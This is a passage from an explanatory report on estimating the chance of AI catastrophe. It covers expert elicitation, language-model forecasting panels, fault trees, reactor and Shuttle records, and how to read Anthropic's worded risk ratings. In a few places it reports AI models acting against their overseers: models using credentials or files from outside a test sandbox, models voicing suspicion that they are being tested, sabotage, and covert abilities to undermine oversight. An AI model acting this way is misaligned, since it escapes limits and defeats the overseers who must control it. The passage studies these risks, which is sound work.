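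### Writing seed questions about AI

Seed questions should resemble the target questions, which is hard to achieve for a kind of disaster that has never happened. Even in established fields, seed questions take a lot of work. Cooke and colleagues report that agreeing on the best set often takes longer than coming up with the questions, and they advise having a subject specialist on the analyst's team. Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

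Some past studies are fairly close to the board's subject. One panel estimated how doses of bioterrorism agents affect people, and another answered questions about terrorism. In Colson and Cooke's tests, weighting experts by performance produced combined scores about 2.0 times as high as weighting them equally in the first study, and 1.3 times in the second. Because both tests used questions with known answers, the results are encouraging for questions about pathogens or attacks, but not for a forecast of mass death through AI.

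The choice of seed questions could also determine whose estimate gets the most weight. In the forecasts described earlier, experts did better on AI test scores, and superforecasters did better on whether AI would help novices in a laboratory. Superforecasters generally give lower estimates of AI risk, so questions about laboratory work would tend to lower the board's combined estimate, while questions about AI test scores would tend to raise it. An outsider should choose questions of both kinds before anyone sees the advisers' estimates.

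Test questions about AI also tend to depend on one another, since an expert who misjudges the pace of progress will miss several answers for the same reason. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* notes that earlier debates about the model overlooked this dependence. The dependence is hard to correct for from the answers alone, because all the experts face the same set of true values. When most of them miss, an analyst can't easily tell whether they judged badly or had the same bad luck.

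If the test questions are not independent, even expert B might not deserve to be dropped. Suppose B's ten questions were two groups of five near-duplicates, worth about two independent questions. The analyst would then have dropped B for what amounts to two mistakes. Using *N* = 2 in the formula raises B's accuracy score from 0.0001 to about 0.24. A's score becomes 0.96, so the ratio between them falls from almost 7,000 to about four.

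### Measurable inputs

The best reply to these objections is to use the classical model for the parts of the problem that somebody can measure, and not for the catastrophe itself. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the risk from AI-assisted attacks into four factors:

- how many attackers there are
- how many attempts each makes in a year
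- how likely they are to succeed at each step
- how much damage a successful attack does

A success rate over many attempts is a quantity, so it can have percentiles, and so can the other three.

Companies already have results that they could turn into good seed questions. A company could ask an outside adviser who hasn't seen the results how many of 5,000 simulated attacks its monitoring system caught last quarter, or what share of a new set of hacking tasks its current model completed. The target question could be the same measurement for the next model. Once that result was known, the company could use it to test the weights out of sample.

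Weighting experts by performance could settle some tenfold disagreements. Suppose the two advisers put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and 1% only because the first expects the company's safeguards to miss 1% of dangerous requests and the second expects them to miss 10%. Their answers to seed questions about earlier safeguards can show whose ranges deserve more trust, and tests of the new safeguards can then show whose predicted miss rate was closer.

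But if the advisers disagree about how often a missed request leads to mass death, there is no measurement to check their answers against, and their performance on the other questions is weak evidence about who is right. The classical model can therefore improve several inputs to a risk estimate and leave the most important one as uncertain as before. The board should weight the advisers separately for each input, so that an adviser who predicts detection rates well does not automatically get the most say about how attacks escalate.

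### Expert panels in AI risk studies

Researchers who estimate AI risk have mostly used a lighter procedure, the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts first make private estimates, then see one another's answers, discuss them and revise their own privately. An analyst then combines the results. A team can use the protocol with or without seed questions.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a two-hour online workshop that used this approach. Experts estimated how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with help from a language model at each of five ability levels. Each level was represented by a hacking task of a different difficulty. For each task, the experts had 7.5 minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in groups and 2.5 minutes to revise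 it.

The organizers also told the experts that the attacker would succeed 25% of the time without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts needed a baseline to estimate how much AI adds, but this one may have anchored their answers. If the true baseline had been 2.5%, they might have given much lower estimates for every task.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents a later set of cyberattack models, with inputs estimated by nine cybersecurity experts whom the researchers chose for convenience. One scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, had ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability per factor, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons. Adding 20 test questions would have required 40% more estimates from each expert.

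The experts gave a "highest and lowest plausible value" for each input instead of fixed percentiles. The researchers cite evidence that this deliberately vague wording reduces bias. The wording also makes the ranges hard to score, because nobody has said how often the true value should fall outside a "plausible" range. If the experts had to give 5th and 95th percentiles, an analyst could check their ranges with the classical model.

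Jackson and colleagues report more basic doubts from their 2026 workshop. Few people know enough about both AI and the relevant danger, and there are often no true answers to score them against. Participants were also unsure whether professional forecasters or simulated experts could replace real experts.

### Panels of language models

Simulated experts would solve the shortage of people and time. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave copies of a language model different specialist roles and had them make estimates, read a summary of the panel's reasons, and revise their estimates. A Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months, but an analyst can rerun a simulated panel whenever new evidence arrives.

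To check accuracy, the researchers had panels of five predict how often various AI systems succeeded on three sets of cybersecurity tests, given the other systems' results. Predictions from the two strongest models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real results. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and tests, the correlation fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. The panels had evidently relied on knowledge about particular systems, which helps in predicting a known system's results but may help less with a model that nobody has trained yet.

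The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. That is good for success rates spread across the whole scale, but it is at least five times the gap between 0.1% and 1%. The panels were also overconfident. Their ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tests, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. If a human expert gave such ranges as 5th to 95th percentiles and they contained only four of ten true values, with three below the ranges and three above, the expert's accuracy score would be about 0.002.

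Simulated panels also mostly agreed with human experts in three earlier studies, including one on sea-level rise. The two groups differed most on long-range forecasts and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain. Agreement can't show that either group is right. Disagreements were sometimes more useful, because an analyst can read the models' reasoning and ask again. In the ransomware study, a consistent gap came from an ambiguous question, and the panels gave consistent answers once the researchers clarified it.

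Lorenz and Fritz did not weight the simulated experts by performance, but *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied a version of Cooke's weights to panels of different language models. The weights helped most when some models were unreliable in only some subjects, because the panel could leave out their answers in those subjects and still use the rest. The weights were useful without many seed questions, though more questions made the estimates of each model's reliability in a subject more stable.

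A language model can answer hundreds of seed questions in an afternoon, far more than a human adviser would tolerate, so a board could test the model's 99.9th percentiles. The board would then be limited by the number of suitable questions, which need independent answers that the model has not seen in training. A company could probably find enough of them only in its own unpublished test results. Passing would show that the model can judge rare results in those tests, but not that it can judge the chance of a catastrophe.

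## Building the number from parts, and allowing for a wrong argument

People who cannot judge very small probabilities directly may still be able to calculate them from larger ones. In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, the chance of winning the jackpot is

6/49 × 5/48 × 4/47 × 3/46 × 2/45 × 1/44 = 1 in 13,983,816

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that we could not run lotteries if we could never get probabilities below one in a million right. Nobody has a feel for a one-in-14-million chance of winning, but we can calculate it by multiplying factors that are each between 2% and 13%. The best argument that an adviser could tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk relies on the same method. The adviser breaks the catastrophe into steps that are each likely enough to estimate, then multiplies their probabilities.

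### Fault trees

Engineers do this with fault trees. They start from the failure they fear, such as a melted reactor core, and work back to the smaller failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must all happen together, and add the probabilities when any one failure would be enough, which is nearly exact when the probabilities are small. An event tree works forwards from a first fault, such as a broken pipe, through each safety system that might stop it. Together these methods make up probabilistic risk assessment, which lets engineers use the failure rates of parts that fail often, such as pumps and valves, to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

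Multiplying the probabilities is only right if the failures are independent. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, and each fails 1% of the times it is needed. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail together 0.01% of the time. But if one in ten of each pump's failures comes from a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps, the chance of losing both is 0.1% + 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.11%, 11 times as high.

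Early reactor analysts badly misjudged the chance of a major accident. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put it at around one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1965 a contractor calculated a chance of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The commission found the contractor's figures far too optimistic and traced the error to failures with a common cause, according to Bartel's *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016).

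### Four steps to an AI catastrophe

An adviser could break down the risk from the next AI model into four steps. The second column of this table has a made-up estimate for each step, and the estimates multiply to 0.1%.

| Step | Adviser's estimate | If tests underrate the model | If they don't | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can give essential help with a mass attack | 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
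| Somebody tries to use it for one | 25% | 65% | 15% | 45% |
| The safeguards fail to stop them | 10% | 30% | 5% | 27% |
| The attack kills more than 10% of humanity | 20% | 40% | 15% | 39% |
| **Product** | **0.1%** | **4.7%** | **0.01%** | **0.95%** |

None of the four estimates is below 10%, so each is in the range where forecasters have long track records. An adviser who answered 36%, 44%, 18% and 36% instead would arrive at 1%. The tenfold disagreement between the board's two advisers could therefore consist of four disagreements of less than a factor of two, which they could discuss one at a time. But four modest errors in the same direction would also make the total wrong by a factor of ten.

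The other columns show the effect of a shared cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company's tests have badly underrated the model. Such a model would be more useful to attackers, attract more of them once word got around, and be harder to contain. Each of the adviser's estimates is the correct average over the two cases, but multiplying those averages gives an answer almost ten times too low. The overall risk is 0.2 × 4.7% + 0.8 × 0.01%, or about 0.95%.

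The adviser can avoid this mistake by estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If the model turns out to be able to help with a mass attack, the tests have probably underrated it, so the chance that somebody tries is 45% rather than 25%. The last column gives all four of these conditional probabilities, and their product is the correct 0.95%. Few people will make such adjustments accurately in their heads.

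Omitting a pathway can make the estimate just as wrong. The four steps cover an attacker who misuses the model, but not a model that pursues its own goals. If that second pathway adds 0.9% to the adviser's 0.1%, the true total is 1%, even if the adviser got all four steps right. Listing more pathways would help, but people tend to give a higher total when they judge an event in parts, whether or not the parts are likely.

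### The reactor record

Reactors provide the longest test of such calculations. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led a team of more than 50 people, who spent three years on it. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares this estimate with what happened. Three core-melt accidents occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two occurred within the first 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the predicted rate.

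If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would have been about 4%. But three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 reactor-years, a wider range than the gap between the estimates of the board's two advisers.

Defenders of the study reply that Rasmussen's team analysed only two reactors, both American, and that Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. Chernobyl's operators also made kinds of mistakes that risk analysts did not yet try to model. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked instruments that would have shown the operators what was wrong, and the study had not allowed for this. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as an accident from a known type of risk, and one such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the figure Rasmussen's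 team gave.

The physicist Robert Budnitz served on an official panel that reviewed the study in 1978. He told an audience at the commission in 2015 that the study had missed no important sequence of events and that its frequencies were "more or less right". The team had also found that small leaks of coolant mattered more than engineers had thought, and a small leak led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

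These replies are fair to Rasmussen's team, but they don't make its estimate reliable. Someone living near a reactor needs to know the chance of any meltdown, including those that analysts did not think to model. Budnitz's own panel had complained that the study handled earthquakes, fires and human error poorly and greatly understated its uncertainties. The team did consider tsunamis, but judged the risk negligible because designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect, and the wave that hit Fukushima was larger than its designers had expected.

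The Fukushima accident also melted three cores at once. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, explain that the standard method treats each reactor separately and neglects failures that spread. In a record of 99 nuclear incidents and accidents, they found that accidents costing over a billion dollars were about 100 times as frequent as the calculations implied. Accidents ten times as costly were only about one-fifth as frequent. A simple cascade would produce this pattern if each stage did ten times the damage of the last and had a one-in-five chance of leading to the next.

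After Chernobyl, the rate of nuclear incidents fell by about 70%, but the share that became very costly did not change noticeably. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, also found that accidents per reactor had become rarer since the 1970s, yet Fukushima accounted for almost 60% of the damage from 174 accidents since 1946. Better engineering evidently prevented many small accidents without making the remaining ones less likely to grow into large ones. Similarly, an AI developer could report fewer and fewer minor incidents while each one remained just as likely to become a major one.

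In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that "absolute values of risks should not be used uncritically." According to Sornette and colleagues, engineers now use these assessments mainly to find a plant's weak points and choose improvements, which is easier than getting the total right. A board could use the four-step breakdown the same way, to learn whether better safeguards or better tests would reduce the risk more.

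### The Space Shuttle record

NASA designed the Space Shuttle without mathematical risk analysis, which it had stopped using after getting unacceptably pessimistic results for the Apollo programme, according to *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*. The physicist Richard Feynman helped investigate the loss of the Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, he noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

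NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68. That result is about 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. So two groups in the same organization can give very different estimates of a small probability, and one can be far closer to the truth.

Yet the engineers also seem to have been too optimistic about the early flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied NASA's latest risk model, which included the lessons of 30 years of flights, to the Shuttle as it was at each stage, and estimated the risk at 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 by the end. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, reported that an earlier version of the analysis gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. The risk hardly fell over those 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the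 main dangers. It then fell in steps, mostly after accidents.

The shuttle flights could not have shown which estimate was right. The two estimates differed by a factor of ten, like those of the board's advisers. After 24 flights without a loss, the record favoured the engineers' 1 in 100 over the hindsight figures by 11 to 1. *Challenger* broke up on the 25th flight, and the odds fell to 1.1 to 1, almost even.

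To estimate what a detailed assessment would have predicted before the 25th flight, Benjamin and colleagues removed the lessons of both accidents from the model. They concluded that the true risk at that time was about five times the predicted risk. For early flights of other rockets, they put the ratio of total risk to known risk at about ten for the Soviet Soyuz family and three for the American Atlas. The ratio was about one for the Delta because its designers had started from an older rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

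Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, give a reason for such gaps. Risk assessments usually describe a mature rocket, after testing and flights have exposed many of its faults. A new AI generation is more like a rocket on its first flights. If the board multiplied its adviser's 0.1% by three to ten, it would get 0.3% to 1%, a range that includes its 0.5% limit. Nobody knows whether correction factors from rockets apply to AI, but they suggest that an honest and careful calculation can be too low by about as much as the two advisers' estimates differ.

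### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues propose a correction that covers any kind of mistake. They wrote about particle colliders, which some people feared might create a black hole or some other object that would destroy the Earth. A safety report that puts this risk at one in a billion gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

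P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose an argument puts the risk from an AI model at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and in that case the risk would be 5%. Then

P(*X*) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000501

The total is 0.05%, about 500 times the argument's own figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Even if the company refined its analysis until the argument gave one in a billion, the total would still be 0.05%.

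A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide possible flaws into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth without knowing about radioactivity. The model may leave something out, as in a 1954 nuclear test that produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because its designers had overlooked a reaction. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation.

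One collider safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, over a million times the risk it was meant to establish. Two researchers noticed a gap in the reasoning after the collider had been running for five years. The safety case relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but anyone able to observe that must live on a planet that survived. The researchers repaired the argument and still found the risk to be tiny.

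### Are the added numbers only guesses?

The formula replaces one uncertain number with three. Nobody can measure the chance that an argument is flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is even harder to measure. Ord and colleagues agree that both numbers are very hard to estimate, but argue that even crude values can show that a tiny figure is not credible. Leaving out the second term is also a guess, because it amounts to assuming that the argument can't be wrong.

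A board can also work out how unlikely a serious flaw in the argument must be for the total risk to stay below a given level. If the argument puts the risk at 0.1%, and the risk would be 5% if the argument failed, the total stays below 0.5% only if the chance of a serious flaw is below about 8%. Directors may not know that chance, but they can ask whether anyone has given them a good reason to think it is that low.

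Another objection is that mistakes could make the true risk lower as well as higher. Ord and colleagues reply that almost any alternative to an estimate of one in a billion is higher. This reply is weaker for the board's advisers, because if the argument for 1% is wrong, the true risk could easily be 0.1%. The formula reliably raises extremely low estimates, but it could raise or lower an estimate of 1%.

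For AI, the hardest input is the risk if the argument fails, because it depends on what a person would believe without the argument. In the 2023 project that brought sceptics and concerned experts together, the two groups' median estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.12% and 20%. Suppose both groups assess the same argument that a new model's risk is 0.1%, and both see a 10% chance that the argument is flawed. If they use 0.12% and 20% as the risk in that case, the sceptics' overall estimate is 0.10% and the concerned experts' is 2.1%. The difference comes entirely from what each group believed without the argument, and the formula doesn't resolve that disagreement.

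A second, independent argument would help more. If it also gave 0.1% and had its own 10% chance of being flawed, there would be only a 1% chance that both were flawed, and the concerned experts' estimate would fall to about 0.3%. Physicists made several such arguments for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that tiny black holes should evaporate, and that any that didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, as they would have to do to be dangerous. If black holes could both survive and lose their charge, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. AI developers would need arguments that rely on different evidence, because two that rely on the same behavioural tests could fail together, like the two pumps.

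### Why the average can be far above the typical case

Uncertainty about the steps creates another gap. Suppose each of four steps is equally likely to have a probability of 5% or 50%, and the steps are unrelated. The possible risks are then:

| Number of steps at 50% | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 16 | 0.0006% |
| One | 4 in 16 | 0.006% |
| Two | 6 in 16 | 0.06% |
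| Three | 4 in 16 | 0.6% |
| Four | 1 in 16 | 6% |

The median risk is 0.06%, but the mean is 0.57%, about nine times as high. Two-thirds of the mean comes from the one case in 16 in which every step is likely. Two advisers with the same beliefs could therefore report figures on opposite sides of the board's limit if one gave the median and the other the mean. The board needs the mean, because the overall chance of a catastrophe is the average of the risks in all the cases, weighted by how likely each case is.

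In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used this effect to explain why we see no alien civilizations even though the expected number may be large. A 2022 essay applied their method to AI. It surveyed 42 people from online forums about AI risk, who estimated the probability of each of six steps towards an out-of-control AI permanently disempowering humanity. It then combined their answers 5,000 times, each time drawing one person's answer at random for each step. About half the combinations gave a risk below 3%. The geometric mean of the odds corresponded to a risk of 1.6%, while the ordinary mean of the risks was about 9.6%.

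The main criticism is that the method mixes answers from different people, when each person's answers belong together. One commenter imagined a person who gives every step 10% and another who gives every step 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Drawing each step at random from either person gives an average of only 2.6%, because most combinations include at least one low answer. If both people have coherent views of how AI will develop, the mixed combinations describe futures that neither expects.

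The author acknowledged that this was the most serious weakness, but found only modest correlations between the survey's answers. When he multiplied each person's own six answers, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3% and the ordinary mean from 9.6% to 17.3%. The survey supports the claim that the risk may well be lower than the average, but it doesn't justify using 1.6% as the chance of catastrophe, because that figure gives too little weight to the cases in which the danger is high.

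### Risk models for AI

Researchers have begun to adapt these engineering methods to AI, and they acknowledge that some fit poorly. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that nobody can take a neural network apart into components with known failure rates, and that an AI system may fail in new ways. They compare the task to assessing a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

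In their method, assessors go through a model's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then assign likelihoods in broad bands, such as one for each power of ten, and write down their evidence and assumptions. Bands imply less false precision than exact figures, but one that ran from 0.1% to 1% would include the estimates of both of the board's advisers. There is also no record of AI catastrophes to check the assessors' choice of bands against.

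Murray and colleagues aim for more precise results. They divide the risk from AI-assisted attacks into four factors, estimate the risk without AI, and then ask experts how much a model with a given test score would change each factor. The experts give ranges, and a computer draws thousands of random values from these to produce a distribution of total harm. They can then make statements such as "there is a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year", and the distribution also preserves the difference between the mean and the median.

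Murray and colleagues believe that this lets them make overall claims with high confidence. But the simulation includes only the uncertainty that the experts put into it. The method models representative scenarios rather than all of them, and the simulation cannot detect a missing one. The researchers acknowledge that the results are not easy to check because data on harm from AI is scarce. They have tested the method mostly on cyberattacks and do not claim that it works for risks that spread gradually through society.

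Jackson and colleagues compare this approach with Bayesian networks, which explicitly specify how each event changes the probability of the others. A network could handle the earlier example, in which a failure of the company's tests makes all four steps more likely. But it needs a probability for every combination of causes, so a step with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten needs 1,024. Experts find it hard to estimate these accurately. How to validate either kind of model is still on the workshop's list of open problems.

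Another approach is the safety case, in which a developer makes a structured argument that a system is safe enough. A reviewer can then ask how much confidence the argument deserves. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right 19 times out of 20, so the prediction deserves 95% confidence. A developer can make a strong claim that deserves less confidence, such as "this model poses no cyber risk", or a weaker one that deserves more, such as a limit on the chance of damage above a certain amount.

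They needed 99.3% confidence in each of seven parts to reach 95% overall, assuming that the parts are independent. They used a simulated panel of language models to make the estimates for each part easier to reproduce. Another team can rerun such a panel and see how it reached its answer, but an answer that is reproduced can still be wrong.

Even with 95% confidence in the argument, the remaining doubt could use up the board's entire 0.5% limit. If the risk of catastrophe is zero when the argument is sound and 10% when it is not, the 5% of doubt contributes 0.05 × 10%, or 0.5%. The forecaster's 95% comes from a record of past forecasts, but nobody has a record of how often safety cases for frontier AI turn out to be wrong, so a developer's 95% is another expert judgment.

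## Reading a developer's statement that catastrophic risk is low

Developers usually publish such judgments in words rather than numbers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has rated the danger from its models repeatedly since October 2025, so readers can follow how its wording changed and what the changes were based on.

### Five ratings in thirteen months

The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 would act against its intentions and so contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic followed it with a *Risk Report* in February 2026, an *Alignment Risk Update* in April for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and a second Risk Report in August. In November Anthropic rated its newest model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives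 with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
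| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

In April Anthropic thought the risk had grown but still called it "very low". The phrase must therefore cover a range of risk levels, and readers could not tell how much the risk had risen within that range with the new model.

The November rating was still "low", even though one kind of bad behaviour had become about a thirteenth as common. In tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic said made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The two findings may have cancelled out, or neither may have been large enough to change the rating.

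### What the ratings refer to

When Anthropic (2026) introduced its Risk Reports, it wrote that they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the reports gave their ratings in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, requires a risk assessment for each threat and one overall, though its main text sets no numerical scale for either.

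The policy does contain numbers for what a model can do. A model would cross one threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if automation doubled the pace of AI progress. When Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 does not reach its higher thresholds, that is a claim about the model's abilities. The likelihood of a catastrophe also depends on who uses the model, how it tends to behave and how well the safeguards work.

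Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", with existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems as examples. In February it also gave an illustrative figure for the harm from sabotage by its models, saying the cases it worried about most would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. The figure doesn't measure how likely such sabotage is.

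Suppose later models carry a 4% risk of catastrophe, and sabotage by the current model would raise that to 6%. If the chance of such sabotage is 1%, the current model adds 0.02 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A developer who calls the risk "very low" could mean either the 1% or the 0.02 points, which differ by a factor of 50.

Anthropic also changed the threat it was rating. In February the threat included innocent mistakes by models in high-stakes situations, and the outcomes were "catastrophic". In April Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes" and described the outcomes as "significantly harmful", and it kept both changes in August. The later ratings therefore cover fewer causes and possibly more outcomes, so the earlier "very low" and the later "low" are not ratings of exactly the same risk.

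A fair argument for avoiding numbers is that a single percentage can hide disagreement. In August, Anthropic wrote of the danger from automated research that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But a single word also hides that disagreement, and the company could have published the range of its staff's estimates.

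### How differently people read the same words

In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to describe a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ran from about 20% to about 80%. They had not noticed this disagreement when they approved the wording.

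Readers can misjudge words for small probabilities by much more than a factor of ten. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, studied 120 people taking statins. European guidelines call a side effect "rare" if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. People who read that pancreatitis was a rare side effect put its likelihood at 18% on average. People who read the figure of 0.04% put it at 2.1%, about 50 times too high. The average estimate from the word was almost nine times as high as the average from the figure.

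Institutions that define such phrases numerically have also chosen very different numbers:

| Scale | Phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | Very unlikely | 5% to 20% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| European medicine labels | Very rare | Below 0.01% |

The board's two advisers, who put the risk at 0.1% and 1%, could both correctly call it "very unlikely" as the climate panel defines the term. Neither could correctly use the intelligence agencies' phrase or the one on medicine labels.

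What counts as low risk also depends on the subject. Lina Khan, who called herself an optimist while putting the chance of extinction from AI at around 15%, could sincerely describe 2% as very low, but an aviation engineer would find the same figure horrifying.

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested the climate panel's probability phrases on people in 24 countries. Readers' interpretations came closer to the official meanings when the numerical range appeared next to each phrase. An AI developer could likewise write "very low (below 1%)", which is still rough enough not to claim more precision than the developer has.

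### Multiplying "low" by "somewhat likely"

In August Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment as a calculation. Roughly, a model is misaligned if something that a fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable influences what it does. Anthropic first considered misalignment that nobody had put there on purpose and that could do harm through any of eight listed pathways. It called the danger from this the covered risk and split it into three parts:

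covered risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown context-dependent misalignment

Pervasive misalignment appears across a wide range of situations, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in particular ones. Each part is then a product:

chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

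Mowshowitz accepts these formulas as accounting identities but doubts that anybody can measure their inputs. Anthropic rated the inputs in words. The last two columns below show how two readers might interpret those words, with harm expressed as the chance of a catastrophe.

| Input | Anthropic's wording | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment: expected harm | Low | 1% | 5% |
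| Share not prevented | "Likely to be mitigated" | 5% | 30% |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment: chance | Very unlikely | 0.1% | 1% |
| Share not prevented | "Somewhat likely to be mitigated" | 20% | 40% |
| Unknown context-dependent misalignment: expected harm | Low, with less confidence | 1% | 5% |
| Share not prevented | "Likely to be mitigated" | 5% | 30% |
| **Covered risk** | **Very low, raised to low out of caution** | **0.12%** | **3.4%** |

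Anthropic did not separately rate the harm from pervasive misalignment, so both readers assume that every case the safeguards miss ends in catastrophe. Neither reader is being unreasonable, and they differ by at most a factor of ten on each input, but their totals differ by a factor of 28 and fall on opposite sides of the board's 0.5% limit. Only Reader A, for whom "very unlikely" means 0.1%, could fairly call the total "very low".

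The covered risk also leaves out two dangers that Anthropic rated separately, both as "low": harm through pathways missing from its list, and misalignment that a person or another AI model deliberately engineers. If "low" means the same here as in the table, each adds 1% for Reader A and 5% for Reader B, raising their totals to about 2.1% and 13%. Most of each total would then come from dangers outside the detailed breakdown.

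Anthropic may well mean something much smaller by "low" when it rates a whole risk than when it rates one input. If so, readers need a definition for each use, and they don't have either one. Mowshowitz observes that the rating for engineered misalignment already prevents an overall rating better than "low", and that nobody seems to have a strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium".

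The inputs also depend on one another. Much of the argument assumes that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were wrong. The unknown forms of misalignment would then be more likely and the safeguards weaker. Multiplying separate ratings would therefore understate the danger, as it did in the four-step example where the company's tests had underrated the model.

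### What the August change rested on

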